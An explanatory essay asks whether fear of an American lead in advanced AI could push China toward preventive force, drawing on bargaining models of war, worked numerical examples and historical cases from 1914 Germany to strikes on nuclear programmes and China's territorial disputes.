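# Would advanced AI push China toward an early military move?

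## What would count as an early military move?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and both have nuclear weapons. Some strategists argue that if AI were about to give the United States overwhelming power, China might use force before that happened. This reasoning applies an old idea, that a state has a motive to fight now if it expects to be weaker later. Here, the expected weakness would come from AI more powerful than any yet built.

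An early military move is any use of force or sabotage that China would make sooner than it otherwise would because it expects AI to weaken its position. A blockade of Taiwan over a quarrel unrelated to AI would not qualify, nor would attacks on American data centres in a war that began over something else. Spying, poaching engineers and copying models don't count either, since rivals routinely do these things in peacetime. In practice, the motive would be hard to establish. If China moved against Taiwan in 2028, it would have many reasons, and historians would disagree about how much AI mattered.

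### The vocabulary of AI power

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests the gap between superintelligence and people could be as wide as the one between people and fieldmice.

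An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a toy model in *Superintelligence* (2014). In it, engineers working at a steady pace double a system's capacity every 18 months. Once the system contributes as much to its own improvement as all the people working on it, the next doubling takes seven and a half months, later doublings come faster and faster, and within 17.9 months capacity has grown a thousandfold. The result assumes that further gains keep getting easier as the system improves, which may well be false, and Bostrom meant the numbers only as an illustration.

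A decisive strategic advantage is power so great that one state can impose its will on all others and keep that position. Bostrom's original definition covered any AI project, whoever or whatever controlled it, and set the threshold at "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the term to states and also requires that the advantage last indefinitely. This is a demanding standard. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one, from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with an atomic bomb. That monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

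Patell and Guest think the American state is involved even though private companies build American AI. The Pentagon already has contracts with the leading AI companies, and Washington may draw closer to them as the technology matures. Even if Washington kept its distance, Chinese officials might wrongly assume the ties were close.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attacks

A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War. A state makes a preventive attack because it would rather fight now than face a stronger rival later. Israel did this in 1981 when it bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Iraq had no nuclear weapon at the time, but Israel feared the reactor might lead to one. *Striking First* (2006), a study by the American research institute RAND for the US Air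 Force, uses both cases. It describes pre-emption as driven by a wish to strike first rather than second, and prevention by a wish to fight sooner rather than later. A truly pre-emptive attack can count as self-defence in law, but a preventive one usually cannot.

Politicians have blurred the difference between these terms. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration announced a doctrine of "preemption" that included threats that were far from imminent, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq was preventive by RAND's definitions. Much of the writing about AI and war also uses "pre-emptive" for what is strictly preventive. If China hit an American data centre because it thought superintelligence was a year away, the attack would be preventive.

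### The possible moves

Such an attack could range from hacking and quiet sabotage to assassination and long-range missile strikes, according to RAND analyst Karl Mueller's chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). The possible targets he lists include the laboratories, chip factories, data centres and power plants behind AI, the models themselves, and people, from researchers to investors. Taiwan is also a possible target, both because Beijing claims the island and because its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, including those that American AI companies depend on.

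In rough order of severity, the moves are these:

| Move | What it would involve | Could China hide its part? |
|---|---|---|
| Covert cyber sabotage | Hackers corrupt a model in training, wreck equipment or cut a data centre's power | Often, at least at first |
| Attacks on data centres or staff | Agents or hired proxies damage buildings, or threaten or kill researchers | Sometimes, if the attack is small |
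| Quarantine or blockade of Taiwan | Coast guard ships inspect and turn back traffic (a quarantine), or the navy closes off the island (a blockade) | No, though Beijing could call a quarantine law enforcement |
| Invasion of Taiwan | Chinese forces land and try to take the island | No |
| Strikes on the American homeland | Missiles or other open attacks hit targets in the United States | No |

The order is debatable. An invasion of Taiwan would kill far more people than a single missile strike on an empty data centre in Virginia, but the strike would be an open attack on a nuclear power's territory, and few American presidents could avoid responding.

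Concealment matters because it weakens the threat of retaliation. Mueller thinks it safe to presume that no state could bombard American AI facilities anonymously, whereas a cyberattack might never be traced to the attacker. But an operation small enough to hide may also be too small to achieve much.

Unlike the other moves, a move against Taiwan could have a purpose other than stopping American AI. A blockade might aim to cut off the supply of chips for American AI, but Beijing might invade to take the island while it still had the strength. Both would be early moves, but evidence that China could not stop American AI would weaken only the case for the blockade.

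### The argument in five links

Laid out in full, the case for expecting an early move runs as follows.

1. AI gives the United States a very large advantage. A modest edge, of the kind a better fighter aircraft brings, would hardly persuade Beijing to gamble on a war.
2. The advantage arrives quickly. If it builds up over decades, China has time to copy the technology, catch up or find some other source of strength.
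3. Beijing sees it coming and believes it. Leaders who think of superintelligence as science fiction will not start a war over it, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to think of it in just that way until they have concrete evidence.
4. Some available move would stop the advantage or offset it. Stopping it means crippling the American effort. Offsetting it means gaining something else of value, most obviously Taiwan, before American power puts it out of reach.
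5. That move looks less costly than waiting. An attack could end in nuclear war. Waiting could cost China its independence, or it could cost rather little. Mueller notes that Beijing might be content to be a fast follower, a state that lets a rival develop a technology first, then copies it and tries to use it better. For such a state, an attack on American laboratories would destroy the very thing it hoped to copy.

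The argument fails if any of its five links fails, so someone who thinks each link is likely to hold may still have to judge the conclusion unlikely. For example, if each link has a 70 per cent chance of holding, provided that the ones before it hold, the whole argument has about a 17 per cent chance. The 70 per cent figure is only illustrative, because nobody has measured these chances.

China could attack to prevent an American breakthrough that was never coming. Mueller stresses that stability depends more on what decision-makers believe and expect about AI than on what it can do. If a mistaken belief in Beijing led to war, the argument would have predicted the war correctly despite being wrong about AI. Evidence about what AI can do would still matter, but only to the extent that it reached Chinese leaders and they trusted it.

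No separate link covers American intentions, though they matter a good deal. Patell and Guest name three things that a rival might doubt: that AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage at all, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival, which they call "trampling". The last doubt affects how much China would expect to lose by waiting. If China expected to be weaker but left alone, it would have much less reason to risk a nuclear war than if it expected to be trampled. The same is true if it expected the American advantage to be temporary, since it would only have to hold out until it caught up.

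The argument is also stronger for some moves than for others. Mueller points out that an attacker who stands to lose very little has little reason to hold back, even if the chance of success is tiny. Covert hacking may fit that description. Invading Taiwan would expose China to losses about as large as any government action can bring, so Beijing would need to be confident both that the American threat was real and that the invasion would succeed before invading looked better than waiting. It is therefore consistent to expect Chinese sabotage of American AI and still think a war over it very unlikely.

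### Where the argument came from

Bostrom's book contains an early statement of the idea. Bostrom wrote that a powerful state unable to get hold of a promising foreign AI project might destroy it instead, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. In a race that only one side could win, a nation falling behind might be tempted to launch "a desperate strike", and the leading nation, anticipating this, might strike first. A preventive motive on one side could therefore create a pre-emptive motive on the other. Bostrom's passage named no countries, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote specifically about the United States and China in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner predicted that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq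 in the 1991 Gulf War. He wanted Washington to offer China a deal once an American victory was clear, partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. He also noted an "eerie convergence" between forecasts for AGI and forecasts for China's readiness to invade Taiwan, both of which pointed to about 2027. This brought Taiwan into the argument, although two separate forecasts of similar dates are thin evidence that one event would cause the other.

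Later in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount, and strategists began to ask seriously how rivals would react. One answer, proposed in 2025, was mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the think tank IAPS, distinguishes between the claim that such threats will stop the United States from pursuing superintelligence alone and the claim that they should. Also in 2025, Burdette and Demelash asked in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* which conditions make preventive war likely and whether AGI would meet them. Much of the work of 2026 has been about managing the danger. Patell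 and Guest looked for ways Washington could credibly promise restraint. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, urged the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the race as a two-player game between the United States and China. These writers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. Patell and Guest place the proponents of MAIM at the high end of the range and Zachary Burdette and co-authors at the low end. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but they think either might take the risk if the other's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence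 explosion.

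## Why would a state fight now because it expects to be weaker later?

Two governments could avoid the deaths and destruction of a war by agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the fighting would produce. Fearon (1995, *Rationalist Explanations for War*) treats why rational leaders fight anyway as the main puzzle for a theory of war. He imagines two people with $100 to share. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus $20), so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight.

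A weaker state can still strike this bargain, but on worse terms. If it has a 10 per cent chance of victory, it can settle for a small share, and its rival gets the rest without having to fight for it. So an argument that AI would push China to war must show that something would stop the two governments from settling. It isn't enough to show that AI would leave China much weaker than the United States, or that the two want incompatible things.

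Fearon finds two plausible obstacles. The first is private information. Each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to bluff about them. The second is a commitment problem, which here means that a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. Fear of decline works mainly through the second, which can cause a war even when neither side is hiding anything.

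### A promise nobody can enforce

Suppose the United States is about to become much stronger than China, and both governments know it. Washington would rather not fight while China can still hurt it badly, so it has good reason to offer generous terms. But once the United States is stronger, it can demand a better deal that China will have to accept, and no court can hold Washington to the old one. Even if American leaders are sincere when they make the offer, Beijing has to consider what they or their successors will want later. In Fearon's main historical example, Russia before 1914 could not have bound itself to treat Austria-Hungary leniently in the Balkans once the Russian army had grown.

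In Fearon's account, a declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger. Beijing could be certain that the United States would never attack China and still fear having to give way on Taiwan, on its neighbouring seas or, at worst, on how China is governed.

China would have a commitment problem of its own. If Beijing could guarantee that it would fight in ten years rather than yield, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would have no reason to fight today. It can't guarantee this, because by then fighting would be foolish and everyone would know it.

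*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that both obstacles, especially commitment, create a significant risk of war before one state develops it. The logic is sound but incomplete, because the degree of danger depends on how large the shift in power is, how quickly it comes and what a war would cost. A small model shows how these factors combine.

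### The arithmetic of a closing window

Two states share something worth 1 a year indefinitely, such as territory, influence, or the right to run their own affairs. Both care less about the future than the present, so next year's stake counts for a fraction δ of this year's, the following year's for δ², and so on, which makes the whole stream worth 1/(1 − δ). If the states fight, the winner keeps everything permanently. The rising state would win with probability p₁ now and p₂ from next year on, and war reduces the declining state's payoff by c.

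Fighting now gives the declining state (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c. If it waits, the best it can get this year is the whole stake, worth 1, since the rising state can't hand over more than there is. From next year the rising state will offer only what the declining state could win by fighting, or nothing if fighting would be worse than nothing. The declining state therefore fights if

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ × max(0, (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c)

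Now let the rising state's chance of victory jump from 0.5 to 0.9, with δ at 0.9. The whole stream is worth 10, so fighting now is worth 5 − c. Fighting next year would be worth 1 − c, which is nothing once c reaches 1, and that leaves waiting worth just 1. The declining state fights whenever c is below 4. In other words, it will pay up to four years of the entire stake to avoid the shift, even while its rival is offering it everything for a year. (Fearon's published condition has no floor at zero. With these numbers it would have the declining state accept costs of almost 31, three times the value of everything in dispute.)

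Fearon points out that the cost c measures the pain of war relative to the value of winning, so c is large between states with little to gain from beating each other, even if they would do each other little damage. Two Chinese leaders who accept the same casualty forecast could still disagree about c if one expects American dominance to mean worse trade terms and the other expects it to end Communist Party rule.

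If the same shift is spread over twenty equal yearly steps, the rising state gains two percentage points a year, and no step causes war. When c is 3, fighting today is worth 2 to the declining state. Fighting next year would be worth 1.8, or 1.62 in today's terms, so the rising state has to make up a difference of only 0.38, a little over a third of one year's stake. It can easily give up that much, and it has to give up less in later years. No step would cause war even if fighting did the declining state no harm (c = 0). After twenty years the declining state is as weak as if the shift had come overnight, but fighting was never better for it than settling.

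| Years the shift takes | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting could be worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | War |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.90 | War |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.08 | Peace |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.44 | Peace |
| 20 | 2.00 | 2.62 | Peace |

The exact cut-off between four and five years means nothing outside this example, but speed clearly matters as well as size.

In the model, a gradual shift in power is more dangerous when states are more patient. If δ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the whole stream is worth 100, so the declining state loses 2 when its position falls by two percentage points. The rising state still can't hand over more than 1 a year. War therefore breaks out at the first of the twenty steps, provided it costs less than 49. Krainin (2015) similarly concludes that slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. A gradual American rise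 is therefore safe only if Chinese leaders discount the future fairly steeply. An ageing leader and a party that expects to rule for generations might discount it at different rates.

### How generous could the stronger state be?

The calculation so far makes the worst-case assumption that the rising state, once strong, will leave its rival only what the rival could win by fighting. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that the most the rising state could credibly promise is everything except what it could get for itself by going to war, because its rival would not believe a promise to accept less. War is certain when even this is too little to keep the rival from fighting now. Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when the shift in power over one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the stake after subtracting what each side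 could get by fighting.

If we rerun the one-year jump on this kinder assumption, with war equally harmful to both sides, the declining state fights only if c is below about 1.6, down from 4 before. When c is between 1.6 and 4, peace therefore depends on how the declining state expects the rising state to behave once it can do as it likes. This is why it matters whether Beijing expects the United States to trample it, in Patell and Guest's sense.

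Powell also considers a version in which war destroys a fraction d of the stake. For very patient states, a jump in the odds causes war only if it exceeds d/(1 − d). A jump of 40 percentage points would be enough if fighting destroyed less than about 29 per cent of the stake. If fighting would destroy half or more, no jump is big enough, since the odds can't move by more than 100 points. A nuclear war would presumably destroy more than half, but a covert cyberattack would not necessarily lead to one.

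Taiwan makes bargaining harder because it is a source of power as well as a prize. A side that made a concession there today would be weaker in every later negotiation. In Fearon's later work, as Powell describes it, this alone does not cause war, because the states can trade small concessions that each barely change the odds of winning one. War becomes a risk when a single concession changes those odds a lot, and it is hard to see how anyone could hand over an island full of chip factories in small pieces. Powell argues that even when a prize can't be divided, as people often say of Taiwan, both sides would still prefer some agreement to a war. They could draw lots for it, but the loser would have no reason to honour the result.

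### Fighting over a forecast

In the worked example everyone knows that the shift is coming, but nobody knows this about superintelligence. Suppose the declining state thinks the shift will come next year or not at all, and that c is again 3. It then prefers war only if it puts the chance of the shift above 44 per cent. This threshold falls to 17 per cent if c is 1 and rises to 90 per cent if c is 3.9, so a government facing a terrible war would need to be nearly sure that the shift was coming before it preferred to fight.

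Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, build this kind of doubt into a fuller model, in which each state acquires a new weapon by chance. War is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. When a rival's chance of success grows over time, the state watching it has good reason to wait, since the breakthrough may be years away and delaying war delays its damage. That state attacks, if at all, when the rival looks close to success. The rival therefore has reason to hide its progress, and it may also succeed sooner than anyone expects. Bas and Coe think this helps explain why the United States let the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb, because Washington expected the work to take much longer.

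A state that already has a weapon knows what the last steps towards building it look like. China would be watching for something nobody had ever built, so it might struggle to tell whether the breakthrough was a month or a decade away. It could attack when no breakthrough was near, or wait and be caught by surprise. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state building a bomb while another imperfectly monitors its progress. In that model, chance can produce both surprise breakthroughs and "mistaken" preventive wars.

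Bas and Coe's 2012 model also covers the period before anyone has the weapon. The United States and China are in that period with superintelligence. The incentive to fight then depends on the expected shift in power, averaged over who might get the weapon first. Suppose that sole possession would raise the owner's chance of winning a war from 50 to 90 per cent, and that the odds would be even again if both had it. If each country has a 20 per cent chance of getting the weapon this year, the expected shift is zero. If China's chance is 5 per cent and the United States' is still 20, China's chance of winning a war falls by an expected six percentage points in a year. So a country has more reason to fight when it is far behind than when the race is close. War also becomes more likely if both sides expect whoever gets the weapon first to attack to keep the other from getting it. But Bas and Coe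 think war is less likely at this stage when nobody can foresee what the next technology will do, and the effects of superintelligence are about as hard to foresee as those of any technology.

In the models so far, power shifts whether or not anyone chooses it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments that a government decides to make. If rivals can see the investment, peace holds, because the state knows they would attack before the programme made it stronger, and so it never starts. War becomes possible when a state can hide its programme and hope to reveal it only once it is complete. Its rivals know this and may strike without conclusive evidence. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, notes that the resulting wars can hit both states that were trying to shift the balance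 and states that were not. Debs and Monteiro treat the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example. In a reply on another blog, Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake stresses that their model also relies on a delay between a state's investment and its gain in strength, which gives rivals time to attack.

AI doesn't fit this model well. Satellites can show a large data centre, but not what the models inside it can do. Making a programme visible also prevents war only if the government will give the programme up when a rival threatens it. American companies build AI largely to make money, and Washington might not stop them even if China's threat were credible. If so, the threat would not deter even a visible programme, and Fearon's original problem would return.

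The case for attacking also depends on whether the attack would work. In most of these models, a war settles everything. Bas and Coe mention limited attacks that only delay a rival, but leave them out for simplicity, reasoning that they would happen for the same reasons as full wars. This is a serious omission for AI, because sabotage that delays a rival by a few months may be the most China could manage. Suppose stopping the shift would be worth four years of the stake. An attack with a one-in-four chance of stopping it is then worth one year of the stake, before subtracting what China would lose by attacking. China might well lose less than that in a hacking operation, but would almost certainly not in an invasion.

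### Strong but slipping

*The Origins of Major War* (Copeland, 2000) argues that major wars are mostly started by dominant military powers in decline. A rising state should wait, because it can get what it wants more easily later. Waiting weakens a declining state, and if it is still strong, it has a decent chance of winning now. Where there are several great powers, it needs a clear military lead, since the others may combine against it. Where there are only two, it may attack when it is equal to its rival, and sometimes even when it is weaker. The danger grows when decline looks both deep and inevitable.

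China has been rising for decades, so under Copeland's theory it has had reason to be patient. AI would change that only if Chinese leaders came to believe it was putting their country into decline. A year or two of American advantage in AI would not be enough if they still trusted their economy, factories and engineers to close the gap. This is roughly why Copeland separates military power from economic and potential power. The version of his theory for a world with two great powers is more worrying because it doesn't require China to be the stronger side, but it is debatable whether that version fits a world that also includes Russia, India and America's allies in Asia.

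*When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee 2006) puts more weight on how the declining state plans to fight. It compares twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945 and argues that war is likely if the declining state has a strategy of manoeuvre, but that the shift passes peacefully if that state expects a war of attrition. Twelve cases can't prove much, but the finding fits the arithmetic, because a long war of attrition means a high c.

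Even Fearon doubts that fear of decline often starts a war by itself. In July 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down over Serbia. Their fear made them more willing to take risks in a crisis that had begun for other reasons. If AI affected Beijing in the same way, China would be unlikely to attack without a crisis already under way. It would be more likely to stand firm in a confrontation over Taiwan where it might otherwise have backed down.

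### Politics, allies and other ways out

The states in these models are rational and act as single decision-makers. Real governments are not always rational or unified, as Fearon admits. Leaders may convince themselves that decline is certain or that victory will be quick. Even clear-headed analysts with the same information can disagree about how a new technology will affect a war, because the question is complicated. Fearon suspects that such disagreement may matter more than secrets about military strength. Such disagreement seems especially likely with superintelligence, which no military has ever used.

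Domestic politics can push a country into a war it would be better off avoiding. In Powell's model of a state with two factions, the one in power may choose to fight if winning would improve its chances of staying there. War leaves the country with less overall, but the ruling faction expects a larger share of what remains. This only works if the war is likely enough to go well. A Chinese leadership that lost a war over Taiwan might fall from power, so the same concern for staying in power could just as easily make it cautious.

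Allies are mostly missing too. A two-player model leaves out Japan, which might join a war over Taiwan, and Russia, which might help China catch up. Either country could change p₂ or c considerably.

Perhaps the largest omission is the declining state's options besides fighting or giving in. China could spend more on its own AI, steal American models, build more missiles, or do all three. Bas and Coe assume that ordinary arming can't offset a truly consequential weapon. That is reasonable for one of their cases, in which Māori tribes without muskets faced neighbours who had them, but less reasonable for a country with its own AI industry and a nuclear arsenal. However, Powell shows that a state might prefer one war to paying forever for the forces needed to deter its rival. *Hedging for Better Bets* offers a more hopeful model, in which the declining state is unsure what its rival wants and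 responds with limited containment short of war. A rival with bad intentions then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes more believable, and the declining state can hold off from war even if the power shift is large.

A deal is also possible. In separate work on nuclear weapons programmes, Bas and Coe find that agreements to stop a programme are most likely when it is rudimentary or seems close to success, and less likely in between. A late deal has to be more generous than an early one, so a state that expects a late deal will turn down an early one and keep building.

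## What have states done when they feared falling behind?

Germany's army leaders in 1914 are the usual example of people who wanted a war early because they expected to lose it later. Russia was enlarging its army and building railways towards the German border, and planned to finish by 1917. Germany's war plan required it to beat France before Russia could mobilise, so a faster Russian mobilisation would ruin it. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and had better come soon. The foreign secretary later said that Moltke had asked him in the spring of 1914 to steer policy towards a preventive war while Germany could still win one.

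The First World War grew out of an assassination in the Balkans, and historians still argue over how much Moltke's fear mattered. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders used the crisis to seek dominance in Europe. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility across the great powers. Either way, Moltke had been calling for war for about 19 months before it began, which fits Fearon's doubts that such fear often starts a war by itself.

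### Japan and the oil embargo

Japanese leaders in 1941 could put numbers on their decline. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, and American officials applied the freeze so strictly that oil shipments stopped. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had reserves for two years at most. That autumn the chief of the naval staff, Nagano Osami, told colleagues that the navy was burning 400 tons of oil an hour. Congress had also funded an enormous new fleet, and Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70 per cent of the American navy's size in 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944.

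Few of these men thought Japan could win a long war. They hoped to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, hold a ring of island bases and wait for the Americans to tire of fighting. They thought accepting American terms, including a withdrawal from China, would be worse. Historians disagree about how much the embargo mattered. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and a conflict with the United States may have been coming anyway. It is also unclear whether Roosevelt meant to stop all the oil or his officials went further than he intended.

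Some commentators compare the 1941 oil embargo on Japan with American controls on exports of advanced chips to China, since both withhold something a country needs to stay strong. But Japanese planners could work out when their fleet would run out of fuel without imports. China's data centres can keep running on the chips they already have, China makes chips of its own, and its navy can sail without the newest ones. Japan could also hope to capture oil wells, whereas an invasion might leave Taiwan's chip factories useless. The more worrying lesson is that Japan's leaders attacked a much stronger country knowing that the odds were poor, because they found the terms for avoiding war unbearable.

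### Strikes on nuclear programmes

States have also used force on a much smaller scale, to destroy a technology before a rival could finish it. In June 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in one afternoon and lost no aircraft. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not retaliate. Israeli leaders had wanted to act before the Iraqis loaded the reactor with fuel, since bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material.

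Whether the raid worked is disputed. Its defenders argue that without it Saddam Hussein might have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used Iraqi sources to argue that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons and that Iraq had not firmly committed itself to building them. After the raid, Iraq started a secret programme with more money and people, which brought it close to a bomb by 1991. That programme ended only after a war and years of inspections.

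Israel had a clearer success in September 2007, when it destroyed a reactor that Syria was building secretly with North Korean help. Israel kept quiet about the raid, which let the Syrian government pretend that nothing important had happened. Syria did not retaliate and, as far as anyone knows, never restarted the project. Both reactors were single buildings in countries that had no nuclear weapons and depended on foreign suppliers for what Israel destroyed.

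Iran's nuclear programme has been much harder to stop. Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, but Iran replaced them. Gunmen and bombers killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. In June 2025 Israel attacked the programme openly in a 12-day war, and American bombers struck three of the main sites. Israel and the United States began a longer campaign in early 2026. By August key sites were badly damaged, but experts thought Iran might still have enough highly enriched uranium for up to ten bombs if it were processed further, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

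The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites did a great deal of damage, but nobody outside Iran can now check on the uranium stockpile, the material that worried the attackers most. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said in a confidential report that it had no information on the stockpile, according to Ynet's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). The agency's head insisted in June that inspections would happen, but in late August Iran's atomic chief ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the two sides had a protocol for wartime inspections, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

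*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do so if they had fought the target before, their foreign policies clashed, and the target was highly autocratic. China and the United States fought in Korea and their foreign policies clash, so the first two conditions hold for a Chinese attack on American AI. However, the study covers target countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, and the United States has thousands.

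### When Washington held back

The United States had the best chance any country has had to use force to stop a rival from getting nuclear weapons, and did not take it. While the American nuclear monopoly lasted, some officers and public figures argued for attacking the Soviet Union. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the Pentagon's files, attributes the decision not to attack mainly to a strong American moral aversion to starting wars. There were also practical reasons, since the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe in response. NSC-68, an American policy review from 1950, rejected preventive war on the grounds that an attack would probably not be decisive and that many Americans would find it repugnant. Because the moral and practical reasons both favored restraint, the case can't show which would have prevailed if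 they had conflicted.

In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China to keep it from getting a nuclear bomb. President Kennedy was worried enough to have his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action to prevent it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) recounts these events and the debate among American officials over how much the bomb would matter. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, and that an attack would probably only delay the bomb. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its bomb the following month.

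Beijing might face a choice over AI similar to the one Washington faced in 1964, when a hostile China was close to its first atomic bomb. American officials had the means to attack, but they considered what the bomb would change and concluded that they could live with it. Chinese officials might reach the same conclusion about American AI. But the United States was far stronger than China in 1964, and its officials knew roughly what an atomic bomb could do.

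### How common are these wars?

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often states strike first, because crises that end quietly attract fewer historians. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found three that were pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and Israel's attack in 1967. Even these had other important causes. Reiter suggests that leaders usually avoid striking first because looking like the aggressor would hurt them politically.

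His count leaves out preventive wars, which seem to be more common. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* finds that the two kinds together make up about 29 per cent of 79 major wars between states since Napoleon, or about 23 wars. The figure ranges from 19 to 33 per cent under different coding rules, so it depends heavily on how the researcher reads leaders' motives. Both studies look only at wars. Measuring how often fear of decline leads to war would also require counting the times when leaders feared decline and did nothing.

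The political scientist Graham Allison's project at Harvard looked for every case since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. It found sixteen, twelve of which ended in war, according to the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*. The name refers to the ancient Greek historian Thucydides, who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta.

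Critics have found many problems with the finding that twelve of sixteen rivalries ended in war. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, objects to unclear definitions, missing variables and a biased choice of cases. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* answers the charge of bias by saying that the project sought every case, not a sample. That answer works only if other researchers could draw up the same list, and a replication team at New York University points out that the project never formally defined "rising" and "ruling" powers. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap* shows how easily another theory fits the same cases. Nine of the ten rivalries that involved alliances led to war, while three of the six without them stayed peaceful, so a theory based on alliances also matches the outcome in twelve of the sixteen. DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020)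 recount in *ISSF Roundtable XII-2* that the political scientist Steve Chan worries that talk of a trap could become self-fulfilling if leaders believe it.

Allison's cases fit the AI argument poorly because they involve a challenger catching up with the leader, whereas the AI argument concerns a leader pulling away from its challenger. Both nuclear-age rivalries on his list, between the United States and the Soviet Union and between Germany and its neighbours since 1990, stayed peaceful.

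### When has China used force?

China's own behaviour is better evidence of what Beijing might do. *Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel 2008) examines all 23 of China's territorial disputes from 1949 to 2005. China offered concessions in 17 of them and used force in 6, on 16 occasions in total. It seized less than 3 per cent of the disputed land.

Fravel argues that China tends to fight when its bargaining position in a territorial dispute is getting worse. He measures that position by how much of the disputed land each side holds and how well each can project military power over the rest. China has fought India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, the neighbours strong enough to challenge it on land, and it has fought over islands where it held little or nothing. It made generous concessions to weak neighbours it could have bullied, such as Burma.

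| Dispute | Occasions when China used force | Does a worsening position explain them, in Fravel's account? |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1950–54, 1954, 1955, 1958, 1995–96 | Yes, though he treats the clashes of 1950–54 as a continuation of the civil war |
| Indian border | 1959–61, 1962, 1967, 1986 | Yes, but tentatively for 1967 |
| Vietnamese land border | 1980, 1981, 1984 | No |
| Spratly Islands | 1988, 1994 | Yes for 1988, unclear for 1994 |
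| Soviet border | 1969 | Yes |
| Paracel Islands | 1974 | Yes |

China acted on this reasoning in 1954. The United States was arming the Nationalist government in Taiwan and discussing a defence treaty with it. In July, Mao Zedong told the Politburo that China must find ways to "destroy the possibility" of that treaty. In September, China began shelling Jinmen, a Nationalist-held island just off its coast. The United States and the Nationalist government still signed the treaty in December.

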